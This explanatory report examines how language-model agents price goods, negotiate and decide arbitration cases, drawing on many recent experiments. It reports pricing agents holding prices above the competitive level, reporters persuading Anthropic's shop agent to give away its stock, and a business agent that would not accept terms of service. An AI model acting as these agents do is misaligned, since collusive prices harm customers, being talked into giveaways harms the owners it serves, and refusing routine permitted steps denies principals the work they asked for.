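With a unit cost of $1, the most profitable price is about $1.80. The model began at $1.33 to $1.50, tried prices as high as $5, and by round 224 had settled at $1.82, within about 1 per cent of the most profitable price. Its profit at $1.82 was less than 0.1 per cent below the maximum. A seller charging $1.40 earns about a third less than the maximum.

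The model also did well without the trial period, coming within 5 per cent of the monopoly price in 48 of 50 attempts when the prompt contained the demand formula. Neither task involved much risk, because customers responded to a given price the same way every time. The two tasks show that the model can competently pursue a stated goal, but not how it would choose between a safe price and a gamble.

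### Why a high price can be rational

With two sellers in a similar market, the competitive price is about $1.47. At that price, neither can earn more by changing its own price alone. A single firm that owned both products would charge $1.92.

Keppo and colleagues gave two copies of the model a discount factor δ of 0.95, so a dollar of profit in the next round was worth 95 cents now. In ten runs, the copies' prices settled at $1.80 on average, 22 per cent above the competitive level. When δ was zero, so that only the current round counted, prices settled at $1.47.

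The higher price costs customers money, but it need not be a mistake by the sellers. From the demand function, each seller's profit per potential customer in one round would be:

| Situation | Profit |
| --- | --- |
| Both charge $1.47 | 22.3 cents |
| Both charge $1.80 | 32.7 cents |
| This seller cuts to $1.61, its most profitable undercut, and the rival stays at $1.80 | 36.4 cents |

A seller who thinks only of today should undercut. But suppose it expects the rival to respond by charging $1.47 for ever. Staying at $1.80 is then worth 32.7/(1 − δ) cents in total, while undercutting is worth 36.4 + 22.3 · δ/(1 − δ). Staying is at least as good if

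δ ≥ (36.4 − 32.7) / (36.4 − 22.3) ≈ 0.26.

At δ = 0.95, holding the price is worth about $6.50 and undercutting $4.60, so a seller that holds its price is maximising expected utility, given its beliefs about its rival. Keppo and colleagues prove a general condition of this kind and show that sellers need more patience when a rival is less likely to notice a price cut.

Prices in the experiments moved in the predicted direction. Pairing a patient model with a short-sighted one reduced the excess over the competitive price to 10 per cent, and hiding the rival's past prices from one of two patient models reduced it to 7 per cent. The models also wrote about avoiding price wars, although such explanations are weak evidence of what caused the prices.

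An instruction to "maximise profit" therefore leaves part of the goal unspecified. Keppo and colleagues changed only the weight on future profit and got prices of $1.47 and $1.80. An owner who says nothing about the time horizon or about complying with competition law leaves both to the model.

Two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged 57 per cent above the competitive level. If demand was the same, that is about $2.31, which is higher than a monopolist would charge. At that price each would earn about 24 cents per potential customer, compared with 34 cents if both cut their price to $1.92. Keeping the higher price makes sense only for a very patient seller who expects the rival to treat any cut as the start of a price war. The short-sighted GPT-5-mini agents charged 29 per cent less than the competitive price, close to cost. That looks like a calculation error, because a seller who cares only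 about the current round would earn more by charging more.

### Competing agents and what they can see

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues studied a harsher market in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (October 2026). The seller with the lowest price gets every customer, and sellers with equal prices split them. Competition should push the price down almost to cost, but patient sellers can do better. Suppose undercutting earns a seller the whole monopoly profit once and nothing afterwards, while sharing the market earns half of it every round. Sharing is then at least as profitable as undercutting whenever the discount factor δ is at least one half.

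The outcome depended on how the researchers connected the models to the market:

- In one design, each model set a single price every round after seeing the full history, including its rival's prices. Prices stayed high, and customers kept only 15 per cent of the total gains from trade.
- In another, each model saw a summary of its own results every 25 rounds and returned a set of probabilities from which software drew the prices. Prices fell close to cost, and customers kept 95 per cent.

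Further tests used a market where the products differed. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices high. Hiding the rival's price or summarising the history roughly halved the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level, and doing both reduced it further.

The designs gave the models different information, so this is not a failure of invariance. But it does mean that nobody can infer a model's pricing policy from the model and its prompt alone.

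Agents of the second design also did well against older pricing algorithms, taking 71 to 72 per cent of the profit over 2,000 rounds, mostly by undercutting algorithms that were still experimenting. Algorithms that used the rival's prices to work out what every other price would have earned were harder to beat. One of them took 71 per cent of the profit against an agent of the first design.

Bichler and colleagues do not say that the high prices were an equilibrium, in which no seller could gain by changing its strategy, and some of their runs suggest that they were not. In one run with Gemini 3 Flash, an agent charged the highest permitted price in each of the last 100 rounds. Its rival matched that price in two-thirds of those rounds and undercut it by one step in the rest, earning 66 per cent of the profit. Whether the first agent should have retaliated depends on how the rival would have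 responded, which cannot be determined from a single run. The researchers would have to replay the market with a different strategy for one agent and see whether it earned more.

### Experts who know more than their customers

Erlei and Meub (2026) studied pricing in a market where sellers can cheat, as garages and dentists can, in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*. Copies of GPT-5.1 played four experts and four consumers. Each consumer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and gained 10 if an expert solved it. An expensive treatment cost the expert 6 and solved either problem, while a cheap one cost 2 and solved only the small problem. Experts posted a low and a high price, then diagnosed the consumer and chose which treatment to provide and which price to charge. Consumers who stayed out of the market received 1.6.

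A selfish expert always gives the cheap treatment and charges the high price. It solves the problem half the time, so a consumer who expects this to happen can expect to earn

0.5 × 10 − high price.

Since prices are whole numbers, the high price must then be at most 3 to attract anyone. Theory predicts that competition brings it down to 3, but GPT-5.1 charged much more. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the average prices.

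| Objective given to the experts | Low and high price | Consumer's expected income if cheated | If treated honestly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximise own payoff | 5 and 7 | −2 | 4 |
| None | 5 and 8 | −3 | 3.5 |
| Fairness towards the consumer | 4 and 8 | −3 | 4 |
| Maximise combined payoff | 2 and 6 | −1 | 6 |

For consumers who assume that experts will cheat, expected income was thus negative under all four objectives. Experts in the first two rows always intended to cheat, but those in the last two were nearly always honest, so their prices would have left consumers better off than staying out. The consumers could not know this, and they entered the market only in the last row.

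The selfish experts' prices are best classed as a calculation error. The experts were supposed to maximise their own payoff but earned nothing, because no consumer came. Consumers did accept prices of 2 and 6, at which a cheating expert would have made 4 per customer. In the second row, no goal was specified, and GPT-5.1 behaved as if its goal were its own profit. A firm that doesn't specify an objective should not assume that the model will aim for fairness.

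When the game lasted 16 rounds, prices fell and almost all consumers entered the selfish experts' market from the fourth round, but the experts kept cheating. When consumers could recognise individual experts, the four consumers earned $55 in total, less than the roughly $102 they would have earned by staying out, even though recognition should help them. They seem to have considered whether prices were low but not the experts' incentives. With experts who had no stated objective, recognition had the opposite effect and raised consumers' earnings from $103 to $184, so it is unclear from this study whether reputation helps consumers. A rule that forced experts to solve the problem worked much better, bringing every consumer into the market in one-round games.

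### Claude runs a shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over the office messaging system. Its instructions included the sentence "Your task is to generate profits", but the shop lost money.

| What the model did | Likely type of failure |
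| --- | --- |
| Quoted prices for metal cubes without researching them, and sold cubes for less than they cost | Calculation error, from missing information |
| Did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15 | Calculation error |
| Kept charging $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where staff could get it free, even after a customer pointed this out | Calculation error |
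| Gave a staff discount of 25 per cent when nearly all its customers were staff | A second goal, pleasing customers |
| Announced an end to discount codes, then offered them again within days | Possibly an axiom violation |

The last two are the hardest to classify. The instructions set profit as the goal but didn't specify how much of it to give up for goodwill, and a shopkeeper can sensibly give a few things away. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. If so, the model was weighing an unstated goal against the stated goal of profit.

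The return of the discount codes resembles a preference reversal that customers could exploit by asking again, but it does not prove an axiom violation. Proof would require the model to face the same choice on the same terms, and the customers, the conversation and the model's information had all changed. The model may also have lost track of its decision, because it could not access the shop's whole history at once and relied on notes.

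Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers a later phase with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The model could now always see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic changed the model, tools and prompts together, so their effects can't be separated, but it counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. This supports the view that many of the early losses came from calculation errors.

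The model's generosity was harder to correct. After Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive, discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, even though both gave up all the revenue. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Better bookkeeping cannot fix this, because the model makes these concessions despite having information about their cost. Customers were also getting bored with asking for deals, which makes the later figures look better.

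The shop also offered to take on price risk without charging for it. An engineer asked to lock in a January price for a large quantity of onions, and the chief executive offered 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. The shop would pay the difference if the market price rose and receive it if the price fell. Even if 65 cents was a perfect forecast, the contract had an expected value of zero, so a risk-neutral shop would have nothing to gain from it and a risk-averse one should have charged for the risk. The agents dropped the plan only after another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

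Anthropic also handed the shop to reporters at *The Wall Street Journal*. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), the reporters persuaded the agent to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock.

### Newer models, real customers

Later ventures lost money for reasons that have less to do with pricing. One AI-run café in Stockholm has had so few sales that few prices could make it profitable. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café recently made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

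In December 2026, Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the shop experiment, published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models invent and run real businesses. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each one. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89. It made no sales but spent only $65 per business on advertising.

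Three days is too short to judge a new business, since it pays for advertising before customers arrive. Profit is also a poor measure of an agent's decisions, because spending almost nothing was the right choice if every available venture had a negative expected value. But Faisal notes that Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service, so its low spending may reflect caution about permissions as much as any estimate of profit.

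## Negotiating a price

Companies have started to use language models to negotiate prices. Walmart, for example, uses negotiating agents for small contracts with thousands of suppliers (Liang and Xu, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, 2026). Whether a model's choices are coherent is harder to judge in a negotiation than with a lottery or a stock order, because the best offer depends on what the other side will accept. A generous offer may reflect a preference for fairness, an attempt to avoid refusal, or poor bargaining.

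### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money with a responder. Each gets the proposed amount if the responder accepts, and neither gets anything if the responder refuses. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, and a proposer who counts on this should keep almost everything. Game theorists call that outcome the subgame-perfect equilibrium, because each player's plan is the best one from every point in the game onwards. Human proposers, however, usually offer 40 to 50 per cent, and human responders frequently refuse low offers.

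A proposer who wants as much money as possible on average therefore has to weigh the share kept against the chance of refusal. With U for the sum, x for the offer and F(x) for the chance that the responder accepts x, the expected payoff is

(U − x) · F(x).

Suppose the sum is $100 and the chances of acceptance are these:

| Offer | Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance | Expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
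| $1 | $99 | 5% | $4.95 |
| $20 | $80 | 45% | $36.00 |
| $30 | $70 | 75% | $52.50 |
| $40 | $60 | 95% | $57.00 |
| $50 | $50 | 100% | $50.00 |

The best of these offers is $40. Offering $41 would be better only if it raised the chance of acceptance above 96.6 per cent. The near-zero offer from the textbook equilibrium does worst.

A selfish proposer may also offer an equal split. A very risk-averse proposer, whose utility is the fourth root of the money kept, would offer $50 to avoid the 5 per cent chance of getting nothing. But nobody who only wants more money would offer $60, because the responder is certain to accept $50.

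If the chance of acceptance depends only on the percentage offered, a risk-neutral proposer should offer the same percentage of $10 and of $10,000. But turning down $1,000 is harder than turning down $1, so a proposer may reasonably expect responders to accept a smaller percentage when the stakes are high.

### Six models as proposers

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models, most of them small, play the game with sums from $10 to $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was either a person or another AI. The researchers asked each question 50 times in fresh conversations and required the model to give its reasons before its numbers. In separate prompts, the models named the smallest share they would accept as responders.

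The table gives percentages of the sum. The two middle columns come from the trend lines that the study fitted to each model's offers.

| Model | Average offer | Offer at $10 | Offer at $10,000 | Smallest share accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 8 | 7 | 8 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23 | 15 | 32 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 33 | 41 | 25 | 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44 | 57 | 29 | 10 |
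| Mistral 7B | 62 | 70 | 54 | 47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 | 83 | 44 | 36 |

Four models made more selfish offers as the stakes rose, GPT-5 mini hardly changed, and Gemma became more generous. For most models, the stakes alone explained less than a tenth of the variation in offers, and who the players were often mattered more. Llama 3.3 offered about 92 per cent when it was dividing $10 with another AI on its own behalf, but recommended offering about 20 per cent when it advised a person in the same position.

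That difference doesn't violate invariance, because the money goes to someone else. The prompts also didn't specify a goal; the only question was "How much should I propose and why?" A person who asks for this advice probably wants money, but the right goal for a model playing for itself is less obvious.

Araujo and Uhlig next estimated how much money the proposers gave up. They assumed that a person accepts any offer of at least 25 per cent and refuses anything lower, so the most a proposer can earn from $100 is $75. An even split then forgoes a third of the possible payoff, and an offer of 24 per cent forgoes all of it. When the models advised a person playing against another person, the average losses were:

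- DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 31 per cent
- Mistral, 58 per cent
- Llama 3.3, 83 per cent
- GPT-5 mini, 92 per cent
- Gemma, 100 per cent

GPT-5 mini's offers were the closest to the textbook equilibrium, but they were too low for the assumed responder, so it lost nearly everything. One of its explanations was that a rational responder should accept any positive amount. A proposer who wants money would be wrong to expect people to behave this way.

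The smaller losses are weaker evidence of a mistake, because a real proposer does not know the responder's threshold. An offer somewhat above the assumed threshold may just be a sensible precaution against rejection. In the example with $100, the best offer is $40, yet by this measure it forgoes 20 per cent.

### Fairness as part of utility

Expected utility theory lets people care about more than their own money. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a utility function that includes inequality:

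utility = own money − α · (amount by which the other is ahead) − β · (amount by which the other is behind).

When two players divide $100, a responder who receives an offer of x dollars, where x is less than 50, gets a utility of x − α(100 − 2x) from accepting and zero from refusing. If α is 0.5, accepting $20 has a utility of 20 − 0.5 × 60 = −10, and the responder refuses anything below $25, the threshold that Araujo and Uhlig assumed.

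A proposer who offers less than half keeps more than the responder gets. Each extra dollar offered costs the proposer $1 and narrows the gap between their payoffs by $2, so the proposer's utility changes by 2β − 1. A proposer with β above 0.5 therefore offers half, even to a responder who would accept less.

A concern for fairness can make even splits and refusals of low offers coherent. *Sparks of Rationality* makes the same point about refusals. Like people, most of the models in that study also refused low offers more often when the prompt called for sadness or disgust. However, this effect is well known enough to be in their training text.

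The function cannot explain offers above half, which leave the proposer with less than an equal split would and less than the other player. Llama 3.2 and Mistral offered more than 60 per cent on average. They may have given more weight to the other player's money than to their own, but their written reasons mostly point to the risk of refusal and tend to present fairness as a way to win acceptance. One Mistral reply recommended keeping $1 of $10 to make sure of getting something. That advice suits a player who values $1 almost as much as $5, or one who expects responders to be extremely demanding.

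The second explanation implies a belief that responders would accept an even split less than 76 per cent of the time. An offer of 62 per cent leaves the proposer with 38 per cent. Even if that offer is certain to be accepted, it earns more on average than an even split only when the chance of acceptance at half is below 38/50. People are far more accepting than this. In the human data collected in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), they refuse only about 16 per cent of offers overall, and the average offer is 40 per cent. If Mistral's aim was money, it therefore offered people too much, which would be an error of judgement and not an axiom violation.

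One utility function can fit a model's answers as both proposer and responder even if the model recommends an offer it would refuse, because a proposer may expect other responders to be less demanding. DeepSeek-R1-Distill recommended that people offer another AI 10 per cent. When it was the responder and a person was the proposer, the trend line for its demands fell from about 27 per cent of $10 to 13 per cent of $10,000, so it would have refused the offer it recommended.

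Changing the payoff from refusing gives a sharper test. Bin Tareaf gave responders 40 points for refusing a share of 100, which makes accepting any offer below 40 worse than refusing. The study compared twelve open-weight models' answers to a fixed list of offers under this rule with their answers under the usual rules. Only one, the group's sole reasoning model, put its threshold at about 40. Two moved theirs part of the way, three had no clear threshold, and two became *more* willing to accept low offers. A preference for fairness doesn't explain that last response, unless the model would rather get nothing than end up with more than the other player. It looks more like a failure to work out the new payoffs.

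Generosity also varies between different companies' models. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 per cent of the total in ultimatum games, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. However, a model's willingness to cooperate in games such as the prisoner's dilemma did not predict how much it demanded when bargaining, so a firm can't assume that a cooperative model will give away money.

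### Reservation prices and surplus

In a negotiation, either side can respond to an offer with a counter-offer. A party's reservation price is the worst price at which it would still rather trade than walk away. If a seller's reservation price is $60 and a buyer's is $100, any price in between leaves both better off, and the $40 difference is the surplus. At $75, the seller gains $15 and the buyer gains $25. A different price in that range divides the surplus differently but doesn't change its size.

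Many different final prices are consistent with coherent preferences. A seller who settles for $62 has probably bargained badly, but the choice is coherent if the seller prefers $62 to no sale. A buyer who pays $105 has acted against its own reservation price. A buyer who refuses a final offer of $90 has done so too, unless it wants something besides the good and the money, such as a reputation for toughness.

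Most of the differences between models do not show up in their deal rates. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models against the same simulated opponent, whose rules the researchers controlled. All but GPT-4o-mini reached a deal in at least 93 per cent of the negotiations where one was possible. The share of the surplus these 12 models won ranged from 52 per cent for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro to 69 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o-mini won 19 per cent, less than a simple program that conceded a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to its reservation price with every offer.

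The researchers also calculated the best strategy for someone who knows the opponent's rules but not its private reservation price, urgency or attitude. They then gave the models more information to find out what was holding them back:

- Claude Opus 4.7 gained almost nothing from the exact probabilities of the opponent's hidden characteristics. When it learned the actual characteristics, it slightly outperformed the calculated strategy.
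- GPT-4o-mini barely improved even when it knew the opponent's actual characteristics.

GPT-4o-mini's problem is weak bargaining skill. Claude's problem is more relevant to expected utility theory, because the model could use a fact but not a probability. Comparing Claude with the calculated strategy is a little unfair, because that strategy also relies on knowing how the opponent reacts to each offer.

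All 13 models earned less surplus in versions where the opponent used friendly or threatening language, even though this language gave real clues to the opponent's attitude and should have helped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that warm messages led the models to concede too much.

### Opening prices as anchors

An opening offer can act as an anchor. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) provides the clearest evidence, because it deliberately varied the opening offer. In one example, GPT-4o played both sides of a negotiation over an apartment, with a target of $2,550 for the seller and $1,530 for the buyer. The seller opened at $2,550 and settled for $2,150. When prompted to start high, the seller opened at $2,850 and settled for $2,400, so raising the opening offer by $300 raised the final price by $250.

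In 32 of the 50 cases the researchers examined closely, the buyer reported greater satisfaction after facing the high opening price, even though it agreed to a higher price. Replacing the GPT-4o buyer with o1, a reasoning model, lowered the agreed price in 35 of the 50 cases.

Paying more after a high opening can be rational. A high demand may mean the seller has a high reservation price, so the buyer could lose the deal by holding out. A stricter test would end every negotiation with the same take-it-or-leave-it offer. The opening would then be irrelevant, because the buyer would only need to consider whether the price was below its own limit. A buyer that accepted $2,300 after one opening and refused it after another would have inconsistent preferences.

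Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, looked for anchoring in stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played 100 games against themselves, with a reservation price of 20 to 40 for the seller and 60 to 80 for the buyer. The researchers expressed each price p as a fraction of the surplus,

(p − seller's reservation price) / (buyer's reservation price − seller's reservation price).

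On this scale, the opening and final prices had a rank correlation of 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 did not weaken the correlation.

Some of that correlation may come from the scale. If every seller opens at 50 and every deal closes at 45, these prices become 0.75 and 0.625 with reservation prices of 20 and 60, but 0.25 and 0.125 with reservation prices of 40 and 80. The two fractions rise and fall together even though neither price changes. A seller's opening price also limits the final price, because no buyer offers more than the asking price.

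The openings themselves were rigid. Sellers with very different costs asked for the same few round numbers, above all 50. Ríos and colleagues read this as a failure to calculate a price from the seller's cost, but a uniform price can be right. Consider a seller who can make only one offer and knows that the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 80. At a price p in that range, a seller with cost c expects to earn

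(p − c) · (80 − p) / 20.

For every cost from 20 to 40, this is highest at p = 60. Judged by what the researchers knew, the sellers opened too low, since their price of 50 was at least 10 less than every buyer would have paid. But the sellers did not know the buyers' limits, so they may have guessed poorly rather than miscalculated.

Smaller models sometimes make stranger moves. In an example from *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), a GPT-4o-mini buyer offered a price and then made lower counteroffers. These offers suggest that the model had lost track of the negotiation or did not understand how to make a credible concession. They don't reveal contradictory preferences, because every buyer prefers a lower price.

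### Knowing what the other side wants

When a negotiation covers several terms, a skilled bargainer can trade one for another. For instance, a seller who learns that the buyer badly wants a luxury interior can provide it in return for a higher price. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026), a Salesforce study, tested whether models make such trades. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date and warranty. Each agent's prompt ranked that agent's priorities, and some prompts also ranked the other side's priorities and explained how to take advantage of them.

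The researchers scored each contract from 0 (the agent's walk-away point) to 1 (its ideal outcome). They ran 100 negotiations for each row of the table.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Giving the extra information only to the seller helped the buyer. If the scores, like the study's plots, cover only completed deals, counting failed negotiations as zero lowers the seller's average from 0.39 to 0.31 and leaves the buyer's at about 0.56.

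The agents had understood the information. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers identified the other side's priorities in their written reasoning with over 70 per cent accuracy. But sellers tended to use the list to decide what to give away. When a seller gave up its preferred car model or interior, the final price was within about $1,000 of what it was when the buyer gave way instead. In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the first price either side proposed predicted the final price much better than how much either side cared about price.

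Making the agents plan a trade before each offer did not help. In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15 per cent down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then offered free accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal made sense alone, but they did not build on each other. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations without a deal rose from 13 to 20 per cent, and the contracts were no more efficient.

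The prompts told the agents to maximise their own utility, so their weak bargaining was not due to the lack of that goal. The prompts also stressed the importance of reaching a deal, which may have encouraged concessions. The walk-away point equalled the worst contract the rules allowed, so neither side had a strong reason to refuse any offer. With DeepSeek-R1, Cosentino and colleagues again found that informing the seller helped the buyer.

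### A supply contract with a known equilibrium

The strength of Liang and Xu's experiment is that the whole negotiation can be compared with a theoretical benchmark. A manufacturer with a cost of 30 per unit negotiates with a shop that sells each unit for 60. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment within ten rounds of alternating offers. Only the shop knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in a total of 9,840 negotiations.

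Delay is costly. Each side has a discount factor δ, and a profit agreed in round t counts for δ to the power t − 1 of its full value. Both agents know both factors. If the shop's demand were public and there were no last round, the division would follow from two equations. Let x be the share that the buyer keeps when proposing and y the share that the seller keeps when proposing. Each offers the other exactly what waiting for the next round is worth:

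1 − x = δ_S · y and 1 − y = δ_B · x.

In equilibrium, a buyer who proposes first keeps a share x = (1 − δ_S) / (1 − δ_B · δ_S) of the surplus, where δ_B and δ_S are the buyer's and seller's discount factors. If the buyer is patient (δ_B = 0.9) and the seller is impatient (δ_S = 0.4), the buyer keeps 94 per cent when proposing first and 84 per cent when the seller proposes first.

When only the shop knows its demand, a shop with high demand has an incentive to pretend its demand is low. The benchmark is therefore a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side makes its best move given its beliefs and updates those beliefs from the other side's offers.

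| | Benchmark | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds to agreement | 1.25 | 2.98 |
| Share of possible surplus, ignoring delay | 100% | 95.4% |
| Share of possible surplus, after discounting | 96.4% | 66.2% |
| Buyer's share, buyer at 0.9 and seller at 0.4 | 91% | 71% |
| Buyer's share, buyer at 0.4 and seller at 0.9 | 13% | 40% |

The models found good contracts but took too long, and they split the surplus more evenly than in equilibrium. Neither result proves that an individual agent failed to maximise expected utility, because an equilibrium strategy is only guaranteed to be best against an opponent who also plays the equilibrium. An agent that expects its opponent to haggle and insist on about half the surplus may do best by haggling too. But two agents that take three rounds when one would be enough both lose money by their own stated formula.

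Agreeing to a contract that loses money is a clearer failure, since refusing always pays zero and the prompt told agents to refuse such contracts. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the strongest model from each company never agreed to a loss-making contract. Middle-tier models did so in 0.6 per cent of negotiations and lowest-tier models in 19.2 per cent. Nearly all of the lowest-tier cases came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the two models without a reasoning mode. When the three strongest models negotiated with one another, they agreed to three loss-making contracts in 1,440 negotiations, each time with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the seller.

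In 109 of the 138 self-play cases, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn. Sellers who made the first offer proposed about 60 units on average, halfway between the two levels of demand. A buyer with low demand would sell only about 40 of those and take in about 2,400. If it paid 2,500, it would lose about 100, though the payment would look low compared with the 3,600 it would take in if all 60 units sold. Overpaying in this way is an error in the same calculation that the newsvendor problem requires. Sellers may have made fewer such mistakes because they only had to check that the payment covered their costs.

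More capable models did not always get a larger share of the surplus. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5-mini as both buyer and seller. But against other companies' models, Qwen3-Max kept only 27 per cent of the surplus as a seller, while Gemini 3 Pro kept 48 per cent. When Qwen3-Max played against itself, the buyer got 91 per cent, so self-play results are of little use for predicting how a model will do against others.

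A firm can also tell its agent to be less patient than the firm is. In theory this should weaken the agent's position, but it raised buyers' average payoffs with five of the nine models when the true discount factor was 0.9, possibly because less patient pairs settled sooner. Choosing the best setting after seeing the results exaggerates the gain, but a model that correctly maximised the stated formula should not need a false goal to do well against the same kind of opponent.

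### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) studied negotiation in a real market, where participants had more at stake than in the company's earlier shop experiment. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees, each with a budget of $100, about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting anyone.

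Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, represented everyone in two of them, including the real one. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The real market produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Opus got better terms:

- As a seller, it earned $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item.
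- As a buyer, it paid $2.45 less.
- People with Opus completed about two more deals each.

These differences are substantial, since the median price was only $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. The price estimates could still be biased despite the random assignment, because they use only completed deals and the agents chose whom to trade with.

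Even the stronger model bargained poorly over the bike in one of the all-Opus markets. The buyer's agent opened by saying it could spend up to $100. The seller asked for $75, the buyer proposed $55, and they split the difference at $65. Announcing a budget reveals something close to a reservation price, and splitting the difference rewards whoever opens more aggressively. These choices show weak bargaining skill, but they don't contradict one another.

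Telling an agent to be aggressive had no clear effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. After accounting for asking prices, the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Higher asking prices may have worked as anchors, or those sellers may have owned better things.

One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. The interviews lasted less than ten minutes and the agent could not ask follow-up questions, so it probably made this poor purchase because its goal lacked information about what he wanted, not because its choices were inconsistent.

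Participants hardly noticed which model had represented them. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 preferred their results with Opus, but at least 20 would have had to for the result to be statistically significant. The financial loss was also easy to miss, because the average participant took part in about five deals in the real market, and losing $2.50 on each would have cost less than $15.

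## Deciding disputes over money

When two parties cannot agree on a settlement, they may ask an arbitrator to decide. An arbitrator is a private judge whose ruling, called an award, the parties agree in advance to accept. Arbitrators neither gain nor lose money from an award, so their attitude to financial risk should not affect it. They still have to decide under uncertainty, because they rarely know for sure who is right.

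Expected utility theory can describe this decision in terms of possible errors. Let p be the probability that a claim is valid, a the harm done by making a blameless company pay, and b the harm done by refusing a valid claim. Ruling for the claimant then has an expected harm of (1 − p) · a, and ruling for the company has an expected harm of p · b. The arbitrator should rule for the claimant if

p > a / (a + b).

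If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, the usual standard in civil cases. If making a blameless company pay is three times as bad as the other error, the threshold is 75 per cent. The theory does not determine which threshold is right, but it requires the arbitrator to apply it consistently. Invariance requires the same facts to lead to the same award, however well the claimant writes and whichever side's documents come first.

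### Ninety-nine disputes at a crypto exchange

In July 2026, Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean published *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* on a Wolters Kluwer legal blog. They tested language models on 99 disputes between customers and Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, over matters such as unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges. Lemon sends some of its disputes to Kleros, an online platform where a randomly selected panel of jurors decides each case. The researchers gave the models the rules that the human jurors had used and asked them to rule for the consumer or the company.

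ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the consumer in three cases. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14, which was closer to the human jurors' results. Both models sided with the company in most cases, although the article describes them as leaning in opposite directions.

The researchers then gave the same 99 cases to the next version of Claude, Opus 4.8, which ruled differently from Opus 4.7 in 11 of them. Ten of those rulings changed from the consumer to the company and one changed the other way, so the consumer won five cases instead of 14. The researchers report no repeat runs of either version, so some rulings might have changed even if the same version had decided the cases twice. But if both versions had the same chance of ruling for the consumer in each case, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as ten to one would occur only about 1 per cent of the time.

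One dispute was over a card payment of about $60. The customer had not used the card since 2022, and Lemon produced no evidence that the customer had authorised the payment. Opus 4.7 found a strong case of fraud and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 also found Lemon's defence weak, but ruled that the customer still had to prove Lemon was at fault and had not done so. It judged a data breach at another company more likely.

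All three authors have positions at Kleros, which Ast founded and runs. They recommend replacing a single AI arbitrator with a panel of models, much as Kleros uses panels of people. Their data are public, and the counts do not depend on that recommendation. But the study has no independent measure of which rulings were correct, so it cannot show whether Opus 4.8 became too strict or Opus 4.7 had been too lenient.

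### What the update does to a $1,000 claim

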